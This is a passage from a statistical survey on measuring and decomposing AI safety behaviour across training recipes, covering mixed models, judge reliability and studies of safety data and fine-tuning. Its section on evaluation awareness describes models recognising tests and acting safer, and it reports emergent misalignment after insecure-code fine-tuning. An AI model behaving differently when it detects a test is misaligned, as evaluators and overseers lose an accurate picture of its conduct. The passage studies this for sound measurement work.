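Giving each base model its own effect treats all of its descendants as equally closely related, which is often wrong. If one developer fine-tunes a base model and others fine-tune the result, those later versions resemble each other more than they resemble the base model's other descendants. Linguists face a similar problem when they compare languages. *Computational Typology* (2025) explains that random effects for language families capture only part of the dependence due to common descent, because they ignore the structure within each family. Researchers increasingly use phylogenetic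 methods, which model the family tree itself.

In a simple phylogenetic regression, the covariance between two errors is σ²*t*ᵢⱼ, where *t*ᵢⱼ is the length of the ancestry that items *i* and *j* share. For language models, the length of a branch might be the number of training tokens between one version and the next. Ancestry should be easier to trace for models than for human languages, since many developers name the parent of a fine-tuned model, while linguists have to reconstruct how languages are related. But some developers merge several models into one, and a tree can't represent a model with more than one parent.

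### Architecture and data in 92 base models

Leaving out derived models is simpler. Liu, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Not-Just-Scaling Laws*, included only base models pretrained from scratch and excluded fine-tuned and merged models. That left 92 models released between 2019 and 2024, with 11 million to 110 billion parameters. All were dense Transformers, so the study can't compare them with mixtures of experts.

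With fewer models, the team could collect more information about each. The architectural features included layer count, layer width, normalisation type and attention type. The data features included the percentages of web text, code, books, reference works and academic writing, and the proportion of English. Many developers don't publish these percentages, so Liu and colleagues also had each model write 5,000 to 10,000 texts without a prompt and used another model to classify them. In a check against known pretraining data, the proportion of web text in a model's output correlated at 0.92 with the proportion in its training data. Finer features of style matched less well.

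Liu and colleagues then compared predictions of scores on 12 benchmarks from model size and the number of training tokens alone with predictions from all the features. Using all the features improved predictions on every benchmark, by 3% to 28% in relative terms. The data features suggested a trade-off between language tasks and programming, with the best balance when code made up about 15% to 25% of the training data. Models trained on a larger proportion of web text tended to do worse on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions.

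A feature can improve prediction without having a causal effect, and 92 models are few for so many features. Developers often train several sizes of a model on the same data, so the study has fewer independent data mixtures than models. Combining model families makes the estimates more precise, but König and colleagues warn that it also averages over effects that may differ between families. The proportion of code that looks best across all the models may not be the best for any particular recipe.

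The finding about code is the more credible of the two, because Liu and colleagues cite controlled experiments in which adding code improved some kinds of reasoning. The link between web text and truthfulness has more rival explanations. A developer that uses less web text may also filter it more carefully or replace it with better sources. Scores on TruthfulQA also seemed to fall and then rise as scale increased, so a data feature that varies with scale could appear to explain part of that pattern. Testing whether web text itself makes models less truthful would require training models that differ only in the amount of web text in their training data and in what replaces it.

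## Measuring safety behaviour well enough to decompose it

A controlled experiment on web text and truthfulness would still need a reliable measure of truthfulness. In *SafetyRepro*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) tested one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on the same 295 TruthfulQA questions under 48 combinations of settings, such as prompt wording and scoring method. Its scores ranged from 14% to 69%.

Safety behaviour can violate several assumptions of analysis of variance. It is often a rare yes-or-no event, so its noise is neither normally distributed nor equal across cells. The measured rate also depends on the prompt and on the judge (the person or model that decides whether an answer was harmful), so answers that share a prompt or a judge are not independent. A model may also behave differently when it detects a test, which biases the measured rate by an amount that may differ between training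 recipes.

### Rare yes-or-no outcomes

Suppose a model answers 2% of harmful requests. For a test of *n* independent requests, the standard error of the measured rate is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the true rate. The last column below assumes that the number of harmful answers equals its expected value.

| Requests | Expected harmful answers | Standard error | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
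| 200 | 4 | 0.99 points | 0.5% to 5.0% |
| 5,000 | 100 | 0.20 points | 1.6% to 2.4% |

If a data filter cut the rate from 2% to 1%, a test with 200 requests per model would probably miss the change, because the standard error of the difference is 1.2 percentage points. Detecting the change 80% of the time takes about 2,300 requests per model.

Repeating the same requests is a poor substitute for finding new ones. A developer could collect 5,000 answers by asking 200 requests 25 times each, but a request that elicits one harmful answer is likely to elicit another. If answers to the same request have a correlation of 0.5, the 5,000 answers provide only as much information as about 385 independent ones, by the formula used earlier for related models. More repeats of these 200 requests could never raise that number above 400.

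When the response is a single yes-or-no answer, a training choice with a large effect can also account for a small share of the variance. Suppose half the models are trained in a way that reduces the share of harmful requests they answer from 10% to 2%. The variance of the individual answers across all the models is 0.06 × 0.94 = 0.0564, and the difference between the groups contributes 0.04² = 0.0016. The training choice prevents four-fifths of the harmful answers but accounts for only 2.8% of the variance. Nearly all the rest is the variation that yes-or-no answers have even when the underlying rate is fixed.

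In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested six models on four safety benchmarks, both directly and through three kinds of scaffold (software that adds extra steps around a model). An analysis of variance on the 60,112 answers attributed 15.1% of the variance to the benchmark, 1.5% to the model and 0.5% to the scaffold, with 77.6% left in the residual. Yet one scaffold, which splits a task into parts and combines the answers, lowered the overall rate of safe answers by 7.3 percentage points.

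### A logistic mixed model

The usual remedy for yes-or-no outcomes is a logistic mixed model. For recipe *i*, training run *l* and request *k*, let *p* be the probability of a harmful answer. Then

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = μ + αᵢ + rₗ₍ᵢ₎ + uₖ

Here αᵢ is the fixed effect of the recipe, which the developer can split into main effects and interactions as before. The random effect rₗ₍ᵢ₎ is for a single training run, like the seed effects described earlier, and uₖ is the effect of a single request. The model treats each answer as the toss of a weighted coin, so the noise depends on *p* and can differ between cells. The request effect accounts for the correlation between answers to the same request.

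For rare events, log-odds behave almost like the logarithmic scale discussed earlier. If the standard deviation between runs is 0.5 in log-odds, a 2% rate would typically move to somewhere between 1.2% and 3.3%, and a 50% rate to between 38% and 62%. At the 2% rate, testing one run with 5,000 requests would measure that run to within a few tenths of a percentage point, but the next run of the same recipe could easily differ by a whole point. To measure the recipe, the developer therefore needs several runs, each tested with many requests.

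This statistical model doesn't work well for cells that contain no harmful answers, because the best-fitting effect is then minus infinity. With 200 requests, an AI model whose true rate of harmful answers is 1% gives none 13% of the time. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) handles sparse data with Bayesian priors, which pull extreme estimates towards plausible values. The priors keep the estimates finite but influence them most where the data are sparsest, so a developer should check whether a different prior changes the conclusion.

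Treating requests as random also changes what the analysis estimates. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) uses generalised linear mixed models and distinguishes accuracy on a fixed benchmark from accuracy on all similar questions. Developers usually care about the harmful requests that users might send, so they need the second kind of estimate, which is less certain.

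### Generalizability theory

Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out generalizability theory in 1972 to study how dependable test scores are. A researcher using it first names the object of measurement, such as the trained model, and the conditions that could reasonably have been different, such as the prompt template and the judge. They then estimate a variance component for the object, for each condition and for their interactions, and use those components to predict how reliable a different measurement design would be.

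With *nₜ* templates, *nⱼ* judges and *nᵣ* repeats, the generalizability coefficient for comparing models is

G = σ²ₘ / (σ²ₘ + σ²ₘₜ/nₜ + σ²ₘⱼ/nⱼ + σ²ₘₜⱼ/(nₜnⱼ) + σ²ₑ/(nₜnⱼnᵣ))

The subscripts m, t and j stand for model, template and judge, and σ²ₑ is the variance between repeats. G ranges from 0, when the scores contain only relevant error, to 1, when they contain none. G leaves out the main effects of templates and judges because a judge who is equally strict with every model doesn't change the differences between models. These effects matter when the developer needs an absolute rate, for example to show that fewer than 1% of answers are harmful.

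*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) works through the method with simulated data. Three AI judges rate each of 120 texts five times under each of four wordings of the instructions. The variance is 1.089 between texts, 0.052 for text × wording, 0.154 for text × judge, 0.072 for the three-way interaction and 0.108 between repeats. With one wording, one judge and one repeat, G is 1.089/1.475, or 0.74.

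| Wordings | Judges | Repeats | Ratings per text | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.74 |
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 0.78 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 0.84 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 12 | 0.93 |
| 4 | 3 | 5 | 60 | 0.94 |

A researcher who checked ratings only by having the same judge repeat them would be too confident in them. The repeated ratings had a typical agreement of 0.93, where 1 is perfect, because a judge tends to repeat its mistakes.

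*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) applied the theory to real safety ratings. Three AI judges rated 141 answers by four models to prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark. Differences between judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance of the average score, the interaction of answer and judge for 16.7%, and the interaction of judge and instruction wording for 12.4%. Differences between answers within the same hazard category accounted for 20.8%, and repeats for less than 0.5%. Messing estimates that going from one judge and one wording to three of each would lower the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost. Increasing to five wordings and eight repeats would lower it by only another 5%, at 120 times the original cost.

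Those percentages apply to an absolute score. If the same judges rated two training recipes, the 43.8% would largely cancel in the comparison, but the interaction between judge and tested model would remain. Messing does not estimate that interaction, though there are reasons to expect one. The UK's AI Security Institute notes that automated judges tend to favour longer answers and models from their own family. If one recipe makes a model more verbose, a judge's preference for length could look like an effect of the recipe.

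Adding judges with the same preference would not help. Kishore built a preference for longer texts into all three simulated judges, and it did not show up in the measures of reliability or agreement with human raters. It appeared only when Kishore compared the gap between AI and human ratings with the length of each text.

A judge's mistakes can distort a rare rate even if they don't favour any model. Suppose a judge catches 90% of harmful answers but also flags 3% of harmless ones. If models trained with two recipes give harmful answers 4% and 2% of the time, their measured rates would be 6.5% and 4.7%. The difference in percentage points is nearly right, but the second recipe seems to reduce harmful answers by about a quarter when it really halves them. Checking a sample of the judge's decisions by hand lets the developer estimate both error rates and correct for them.

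A benchmark can also have far more test items than are useful. Hardy and colleagues analysed 22 agent benchmarks, in which models use tools to complete tasks. These benchmarks mostly test ability, but the same formula applies, with scaffolds in place of templates. Rankings of fixed combinations of model and scaffold had a reliability of at least 0.935, but rankings of the models themselves had a reliability between 0.148 and 0.841. Even an infinite number of similar tasks would have raised the reliability of the model rankings by at most 0.097, because the interaction between model and scaffold shrinks only with more scaffolds.

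Gringras calculated a G of 0.25 for a combined safety score across four benchmarks, with a 95% confidence interval from 0 to 0.88. The calculation included only five models, too few to tell whether the combined score is useless or quite good. The interaction of model and benchmark made up about 59% of the random variance, which is a reason to analyse bias, sycophancy and over-refusal as separate response variables.

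### SafetyRepro: 612 combinations of model, benchmark and settings

Li and colleagues tested three chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Yi-1.5-9B. Besides TruthfulQA, they used BBQ and CrowS-Pairs to test for social bias, ToxiGen for implicit hate speech, and XSTest for refusals of harmless requests that sound dangerous. They gave all three models the same items and varied four settings.

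| Setting | Levels |
|---|---|
| Prompt template | Minimal, with a role description, with detailed instructions, or with a request to reason step by step |
| Decoding | Always the likeliest token, or random sampling at a low or higher temperature |
| Worked examples in the prompt | 0, 3 or 5 |
| Scoring | Reading the answer from the model's text, or comparing the probabilities it assigns to the possible answers |

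Probability scoring involves no sampling, so the team combined it only with the first kind of decoding. CrowS-Pairs allows only probability scoring. These restrictions left 612 cells.

For the other four benchmarks, Li and colleagues ran an analysis of variance on the scores read from the models' text. They report one combined share of the variance for the main effects of template, decoding and examples, and another for the interactions. No single setting dominated on any benchmark.

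| Benchmark | Model | Template, decoding and examples | Two-factor interactions | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | 9.1% | 34.7% | 44.8% | 11.4% |
| ToxiGen | 1.8% | 26.6% | 48.4% | 23.2% |
| TruthfulQA | 25.4% | 18.7% | 41.0% | 14.9% |
| XSTest | 9.3% | 22.2% | 53.9% | 14.6% |

The settings mattered more than the choice of model on every benchmark except TruthfulQA, and interactions had the largest share of the variance on all four. That share combines interactions between two settings, such as template and examples, with interactions between a setting and the model, so we can't tell from it how large the model × template interaction is alone.

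The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain. Calculating the sums of squares a second way reduced the settings' share on ToxiGen from 26.6% to 7.7%. The two standard methods should agree in a balanced grid like this one, so the second calculation may have measured effects at one reference setting instead of averaging over all of them. The model's share on ToxiGen is small partly because the three models' average scores were only about 5 points apart.

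The changes in ranking don't depend on the method used to divide the variance. For each pair of models, Li and colleagues counted how often the model that usually lost came out ahead. The table gives the result for the pair that reversed most often on each benchmark. Three models can finish in six orders.

| Benchmark | Reversals, all settings | Reversals, answers read from text | Orders that occurred, all settings |
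|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 48% of 48 | 36% of 36 | 5 of 6 |
| BBQ | 44% of 48 | 25% of 36 | 4 of 6 |
| ToxiGen | 35% of 48 | 36% of 36 | 5 of 6 |
| XSTest | 29% of 48 | 36% of 36 | 6 of 6 |
| CrowS-Pairs | 25% of 12 | Not available | 3 of 6 |

On TruthfulQA and BBQ, some reversals came from switching between two scoring methods that measure different things. On ToxiGen and XSTest, reversals were at least as common when the scoring method stayed the same. By choosing the settings, an evaluator could produce any of the six possible rankings of the three models on XSTest, although one occurred only at the higher sampling temperature.

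Some of these reversals must be due to chance, since a score near 75% on 295 items has a standard error of about 2.5 points. Li and colleagues tested this on TruthfulQA by drawing three samples of 80% of the questions. The order of the models stayed the same under each of four settings, apart from one tie. But the samples share most of their questions, so this is a weak check.

Larger models were more stable on some benchmarks. In a smaller experiment with four combinations of settings, the gap between the best and worst ToxiGen scores fell from 22 points for Qwen2.5-7B to 4 points for the 32-billion-parameter version. On TruthfulQA, however, the gap rose from 49 to 63 points.

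### Why one template is not enough

Two versions of a model trained on different data may also respond differently to a template. Let δ be the average effect of the data over all suitable templates, and let *dₜ* be the effect under template *t* minus that average. A test with one template measures δ + *dₜ* plus noise. More requests with that template reduce the noise but can't separate δ from *dₜ*.

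Suppose a filter lowers the rate of harmful answers by 3 points on average, but its effect varies between templates with a standard deviation of 4 points. Even with unlimited requests, a developer who picked one template at random would have almost a one in four chance of finding that the filter made the model worse. Detecting the average effect 80% of the time would take about 16 templates. A training effect smaller than the model × template interaction therefore can't be reliably measured with a single template.

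The developer can handle this by making the template a factor and testing every trained model with the same set of templates. The main effect of each template then cancels out of the comparison. If the conclusion should hold for new templates, the interaction between data and template belongs in the error term, along with the variation between training runs. More runs will average out the variation between runs, but averaging out differences in the data's effect from one template to another requires more templates. If the product will always use one template, the developer can treat it as fixed and measure the data's effect with that template.

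Extra templates require no extra training. Testing the 48 trained models from the earlier layout on 500 requests with eight templates would produce 192,000 answers, and the developer could have several judges score the same answers.

Reporting only the average effect would hide cases where the same scaffold has opposite effects on different models. In Gringras's experiment, the task-splitting scaffold lowered the rate of non-sycophantic answers by 16.8 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and raised it by 18.8 points for Llama 4 on the same sycophancy questions. The average change across all the models with sycophancy results was only 0.4 points.

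### When a model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to distinguish a test from ordinary use. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) measured it at several stages of training for the Allen Institute's Olmo 3 models. Each version gave 3,000 answers to prompts from MASK, an honesty test, and an AI judge checked the text for signs that the model took the prompt for a test. The table gives the percentage of answers with any such sign.

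| Stage | 7 billion parameters | 32 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 3.7% | 3.4% |
| After preference training | 2.5% | 3.8% |
| Reasoning version | 3.2% | 6.1% |

Most of the signs were weak or ambiguous, and a fine-tuned model may simply comment on its prompts more often. But Heidari and colleagues found that the models' internal activity distinguished tests from real conversations better after supervised fine-tuning than before. Recognition of tests therefore seems to vary with post-training, one of the factors whose effect a developer wants to measure. According to research cited in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), it also grows with model size.

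The evidence that recognising a test changes a model's behaviour is mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites experiments in which adding or removing thoughts about being in a test changed how often models acted covertly. In other work, strengthening a model's internal signal of a test changed its safety behaviour, but the size and direction of the change differed between models. *A Calibrated Instrument* cites a 2026 study by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models' statements that they were in a test had little effect on what they did. Even so, Heidari and colleagues point to a 2026 Anthropic system card, which reports that an outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a model's alignment because the model mentioned being in a test so often.

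A simple calculation shows how recognition can imitate a training effect. Suppose two recipes produce models that answer 10% of harmful requests in ordinary use and 2% when they recognise a test. The first model recognises 10% of the test prompts and the second recognises 60%. Their measured rates are

0.1 × 2% + 0.9 × 10% = 9.2%

0.6 × 2% + 0.4 × 10% = 5.2%

The second recipe appears to lower the rate of harmful answers by 4 points but makes no difference in ordinary use. More requests, judges, templates and seeds would only make the estimate of this difference more precise and increase the F ratio. Random assignment doesn't help either, because the recipe changes how often the model recognises a test. The experiment correctly estimates the recipe's effect on behaviour in tests, which is the wrong quantity for predicting behaviour in use.

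Removing answers that mention a test is not a reliable correction. In Heidari and colleagues' results, the internal signal barely predicted which prompts would lead a model to mention a test, with correlations below 0.19. *A Model Organism* describes a model that was deliberately trained to keep such mentions out of its reasoning but could still infer from the prompt that it was in a test. Even with perfect detection, keeping only the prompts that a model didn't recognise as tests would leave a different set for each recipe.

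A better check is to make realism a factor by giving every model both obvious tests and prompts that closely resemble real use. If one recipe's advantage shrinks as the prompts become more realistic, a likely explanation is that the models recognised the obvious tests. An advantage that stays the same is more credible, although the models may have recognised the realistic prompts too.

Developers with access to a model's internal activity can also try to suppress the signal. *A Calibrated Instrument* describes an experiment by Hua and colleagues, who trained a model to behave differently in tests and then adjusted its activity so that it behaved the same way in a test as with real users. How well this correction works may depend on the model's training. When Heidari and colleagues adjusted the Olmo models in the opposite direction, to make them mention tests more, the effect grew with each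 stage of training. The same adjustment could therefore remove more of the bias from one cell of an experiment than from another.

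## What crossed experiments show about the sources of safety behaviour

Few researchers have varied two or more training factors together and then measured safety behaviour. The closest experiments use models with 1.7 billion to 671 billion parameters, and none repeats pretraining with a new seed. The published numbers from several of them are still enough for a rough analysis of variance, which the researchers did not calculate themselves.

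### Swapping instruction data between base models

*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* examines where language models get cognitive biases, which are systematic errors of judgement like those people make. In anchoring, for example, mentioning an irrelevant number shifts an estimate towards it. Earlier developers had fine-tuned the base model OLMo-7B on Tulu-2 and the base model T5-11B on Flan, both of which are sets of instructions with example answers. The team fine-tuned each base model on both sets, with three seeds per combination, which gave 12 models in a complete 2 × 2 design. The response variable was a score from −1 to 1 for each of 32 biases, calculated by comparing a model's answers to a neutral prompt and to one that should trigger the bias.

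This design would allow an analysis of variance for each bias, with two main effects, an interaction and eight degrees of freedom for seed noise. The team instead treated each model's 32 scores as a point and measured whether the points clustered more clearly by base model or by instruction data. They clustered more clearly by base model on every measure, and the team concluded that the biases originate mainly in pretraining.

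One of those measures, the Calinski–Harabasz index, is an F ratio for many responses at once. It was 2.75 for the base model and 1.65 for the instruction data. With two groups and *N* models, an index of *F* corresponds to a share of variance of

*F* / (*F* + *N* − 2)

The team's plots also include the two original fine-tuned models, so *N* is either 12 or 14. The base model therefore accounts for about 19% to 22% of the variance and the instruction data for 12% to 14%. A random split into two equal groups would account for 8% or 9% on average. Roughly two-thirds of the variance comes from seeds and from the interaction between base model and data. These numbers support the claim that the base model matters more than the instruction data, but not that it is the main source of the differences.

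The base-model factor also covers more than pretraining, because OLMo and T5 differ in architecture and size as well as training text. Each represents a single pretraining run, and the team chose them because their original fine-tuned versions had opposite biases. On one test of whether a conclusion's believability distorts logical judgement, OLMo scored −0.32 and T5 scored 0.50. Choosing such a pair exaggerates how much the two factors explain together, but it doesn't favour either factor, because the original models differed in both base model and instruction data.

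The team found the same clustering in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had fine-tuned on Tulu-2 or a third set of conversations. Those developers updated every parameter, whereas the main experiment used LoRA, so the result does not depend on LoRA. But nobody had matched the other details of their training.

### A thousand fine-tuned models

*Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments Reveal How Data, Layer, and Training Factors Shape* (Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger experiment of this kind, with 1,070 trained models. Its main analysis crosses ten base models of about 7 billion parameters with ten datasets of 1,000 examples each. Most of the response variables are tests of ability, and only TruthfulQA is close to safety. The experiment still shows how the choice of response variable can determine which factor appears to dominate.

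Harada and colleagues mapped 757 models, placing models close together if they assigned similar probabilities to the same test material. The models grouped almost perfectly by base model and only weakly by dataset. Datasets mattered more to how much each benchmark score changed after fine-tuning. Two general instruction sets, Alpaca and UltraChat, raised most scores, while Flan lowered most of them. The map includes differences that existed before fine-tuning, which a developer needs to see when choosing a base model. The change in score subtracts those differences, so it is the comparison to use when choosing data for a model the developer already has.

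The benefits of a dataset also varied between base models. Two datasets could have similar effects on one model and conflicting effects on another. The team trained each base model on each dataset with both LoRA and full fine-tuning, apparently only once per combination, so some of this variation must be seed noise. A researcher could roughly estimate that noise from the three-factor interaction between base model, dataset and tuning method, as in the single-run designs described earlier.

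### Safety data during pretraining

Both of those experiments used base models that other developers had already trained. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (Shang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares two base models that differ more narrowly, SmolLM2 and SafeLM. Both have 1.7 billion parameters, but SafeLM's developers changed the pretraining text by rewriting moderately unsafe documents to add context and warnings, and turning the worst ones into refusals and educational articles. Both base models then went through the same safety post-training.

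Shang and colleagues measured how often each model complied with harmful requests, averaged over four benchmarks. They then fine-tuned both models on school mathematics, which is unrelated to safety, and measured the rate again.

| | Before mathematics fine-tuning | After |
|---|---|---|
| Standard pretraining | 2.58% | 14.16% |
| Safety pretraining | 0.16% | 0.80% |

Fine-tuning raised the rate by 11.6 points after standard pretraining and by 0.6 points after safety pretraining. In an analysis of variance on these four numbers, pretraining accounts for 48% of the variation, mathematics fine-tuning for 29% and their interaction for 23%. Shang and colleagues measure robustness by how many points the rate rises, so they describe the safety-pretrained model as much more robust.

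The interaction almost vanishes on a logarithmic scale, where it accounts for 0.02% of the variance. Fine-tuning multiplied the rate of harmful answers by 5.5 in one model and by 5.0 in the other. Safety pretraining still prevented most of the harmful answers, which is what matters to users, but these numbers don't show that it changed the proportional effect of fine-tuning. The ratio for SafeLM is also very uncertain, because the model's starting rate of 0.16% seems to come from two harmful answers to 320 requests on one benchmark and none on the other three.

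The two models differ in ability as well as safety. SafeLM averaged 27% on four ability tests, compared with 48% for the standard model, and its MMLU score of 26.6% was barely above the 25% expected from guessing. A less capable model may give fewer answers that a judge counts as harmful, so some of the safety effect could come from lower ability. Both models received safety post-training and only SafeLM received safety pretraining, so the table cannot measure the effect of safety post-training.

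Shang and colleagues also tested whether this protection has to come from pretraining. They trained the standard base model with SafeLM as a teacher. The student generated its own responses, and training moved its probability for each next token towards the teacher's. After mathematics fine-tuning, the student complied with 5.2% of harmful requests, compared with 14.2% for the ordinary post-trained model, and it kept an average ability score of 48%. Training after pretraining can therefore produce about two-thirds of the difference that the table attributes to pretraining, at least in this model.

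The method of teaching also mattered. The rate after mathematics fine-tuning was 15.5% when the teacher wrote the training responses instead of the student, and 15.8% when the student wrote them but the teacher was a standard model with safety post-training. Shang and colleagues conclude that the protection requires both a safety-pretrained teacher and responses written by the student. This is a claim about an interaction, but the experiment has no cell with neither feature. The ordinary post-trained model is a reasonable substitute, and its rate of 14.2% suggests that neither feature helps on its own.

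### When the safety data enters

Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, used the same kind of rewritten text but varied when it entered pretraining. They trained models of 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens. Each model trained only on text rated safe for the first 0%, 20%, 60% or 100% of the tokens, after which the mixture also contained the rewritten harmful documents and refusals. The 100% model therefore never trained on the safety data. Some models also trained on documents that carried a marker for unsafe content.

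The team tested each model as a base model, after instruction tuning, and after further fine-tuning on mathematics. They generated answers both with ordinary sampling and with a search that discards continuations likely to lead to the unsafe-content marker. With ordinary sampling, introducing the safety data 20% or 60% of the way through pretraining produced the safest base and instruction-tuned models, and about 20% was best after mathematics fine-tuning. With the search, introducing it at the beginning was best at all three stages.

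The best starting point therefore depends on how the model generates its answers. Because the ranking of the starting points reverses, no change of scale would remove this interaction. As in a split-plot experiment, the design is better suited to measuring the interaction than the main effect of timing, which depends on comparing different pretraining runs.

The team seems to have done only one pretraining run for each combination of starting point and safety data version. The error bands in its main safety charts come from five samples of answers, so they don't include variation between pretraining runs. One run took 32 GPUs six or seven days, or about 5,000 GPU-hours, which makes repeats expensive for a university team.

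Timing is also confounded with amount. A model that started at 0% trained on the mixture containing safety data for all 600 billion tokens, while one that started at 60% did so for only 240 billion. Sam and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that timing must matter because more safety data did not consistently make models safer. That result rules out safety simply rising with the amount of data, but a moderate amount could still be best, or one run at 20% or 60% could have been lucky. A researcher could separate the two factors by giving every model the same amount of safety data and changing only when it appears.

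### The order of post-training stages

Developers can also change the order of post-training stages, which a table of present-or-absent factors cannot represent. If the factors are safety training and helpfulness training, models that received both go in the same cell, whichever training came first. The analysis would therefore put any difference between the two orders into the residual.

The order of safety and helpfulness training can matter even when the interaction between them is zero. Suppose a model has a safety score of 1.0 with neither kind of training, 2.0 with safety training only and 0.5 with helpfulness training only. If the effects add, a model with both should score 1.5. Models trained on safety first might score 1.2 and those trained on helpfulness first 1.8. Their average is 1.5, so the interaction is zero, but the two orders differ by 0.6. To estimate this difference, researchers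 have to add order as a factor nested in the "both" cell, since a model with only one kind of training has no order.

In *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, Plaut (2026) trained models for safety only, helpfulness only, one then the other in each order, and both at once. The models had to complete simulated tasks with software tools, such as increasing a patient's medication when the user hasn't specified a dose. A safe model would check the records or ask before acting. AI judges scored safety and helpfulness separately from 0 to 3. Plaut crossed the five training methods with four starting models, two judges, three seeds and two levels for each of two technical settings, giving 480 combinations.

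The seed also determined which 72 of the 144 tasks Plaut used for training and which for testing. A variance component for seeds would therefore include both the randomness of training and the choice of tasks.

Plaut measures how well safety training persists with the ratio

(safety after both, safety first − safety after helpfulness only) / (safety after safety only − safety after helpfulness only)

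On average, 84% of the safety gains remained after subsequent helpfulness training. When safety training came second, only 11% or 4% of the helpfulness gains remained, depending on how far training could move the model from its starting point.

The order of training probably had no large effect, despite the contrast between 84% and 11%. Across Plaut's recipes, safety and helpfulness moved in opposite directions along roughly a straight line, with an R² of 0.77. If the helpfulness-only model is at 0% on this line and the safety-only model is at 100%, training on safety first and helpfulness second ends at 84%. Training in the other order keeps 11% of the helpfulness gain, so it ends at about 89%. The table gives these positions for each starting model, with the weaker limit on how far training could move it.

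| Starting model | Safety first, then helpfulness | Helpfulness first, then safety |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 93% | 110% |
| Mistral NeMo 12B | 79% | 76% |
| Phi 4 14B | 76% | 60% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 88% | 112% |
| Average | 84% | 89% |

The comparison is rough because the first column uses safety scores and the second uses helpfulness scores. Still, the two averages are close, their confidence intervals overlap, and which training order ends nearer the safety-only model depends on the starting model. A simpler reading is that safety training had a much stronger effect than helpfulness training, whichever came last.

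That imbalance may come from the levels chosen for the experiment. Before this training, one judge gave the four models between 2.2 and 2.7 out of 3 for helpfulness, but only 1.4 to 1.7 for safety, so helpfulness training had less room to change the models. Plaut also acknowledges that the helpfulness training may have been ineffective. Stronger helpfulness training, or starting models that were safe but unhelpful, could reverse the ranking.

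### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning GPT-4o on computer code with undisclosed security flaws made it give hostile or deceptive answers to unrelated questions. They called this *emergent misalignment*. The finding suggested that a small change in post-training data could affect behaviour on subjects far removed from that data.

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, tested how much the effect depends on the starting model. They fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code and on secure code, with two seeds each, for 48 runs in total. An AI judge scored each model's completions of 240 sentences on a scale from 0 to 10, where 10 meant fully aligned. They defined the effect as the score after secure code minus the score after insecure code, which removes any damage that fine-tuning on ordinary code would also have caused.

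| Starting model | Parameters | Effect, first seed | Effect, second seed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | 3.06 | 4.42 | 3.74 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 billion | 1.34 (not significant) | 2.29 | 1.82 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 billion | 0.99 (not significant) | 2.06 | 1.53 |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 1.02 | 1.21 | 1.12 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 billion | 0.34 (not significant) | 1.00 | 0.67 |

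The other seven models showed no significant effect with either seed. Schreiber and Goldstein count misalignment as consistent only if it is significant with both seeds, which leaves 2 of the 12 models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B. But Llama-3.1-70B and DeepSeek-V3.1-Base had larger average effects than Qwen3-235B. Counting significant results hides this, so the averages are a better guide to which models are vulnerable.

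Two seeds per model are also too few to be sure of the smaller effects. In these five models, the effect varies between seeds with a standard deviation of about 0.7 points. It was larger with the second seed in all five. By chance, all five would differ in the same direction about one time in 16. If the same seed gave every model the same order of examples, seed would be a crossed factor with its own main effect, and the models would not provide independent evidence about it.

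The experiment measures an interaction between starting model and data but does not identify which property of the model causes it. Schreiber and Goldstein emphasise size, which correlates with the effect at 0.67 when they include GPT-4o at an estimated 200 billion parameters. This correlation corresponds to 45% of the variance between models and depends heavily on the few largest models. Two of those are versions of DeepSeek-V3.1 with a common base, so they are not independent tests of size. The version with more post-training had about twice the effect of the base version, although both are the same size. Models that were better aligned before fine-tuning tended to lose more alignment, but Schreiber and Goldstein warn that this could reflect a general sensitivity to fine-tuning.

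The length of training also mattered. The team saved each model several times during fine-tuning and looked for the last version with no statistically significant misalignment. In the seven cases where misalignment eventually appeared, that version had already learned 93% of the insecure-coding task on average. For DeepSeek-V3.1, it came at step 8 of 40. A developer could therefore often avoid most of the misalignment by stopping early. But misalignment that isn't statistically significant may still be real, so this method probably overstates how long training stays safe.

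After fine-tuning on reckless medical advice, all 12 models became misaligned, compared with 28% of the combinations of model and seed in the insecure-code experiment. Stopping training early never prevented the misalignment while keeping 90% of the task performance. The medical data are closer to the test, which includes questions about harm and people's safety. An analysis of variance on the code experiment alone would make the starting model look decisive, even though other data can misalign every model in the set.

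Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) examine the roles of training length, starting model and data in more detail in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*. In most of their experiments, misalignment increased as the loss on the fine-tuning data fell, which supports the idea that longer training makes it worse. They also tried several learning-rate schedules on risky financial advice, but none produced a model that learned the data equally well and stayed clearly better aligned. This resembles the medical result more than the code result, perhaps because bad financial advice is also close to the behaviour being tested.

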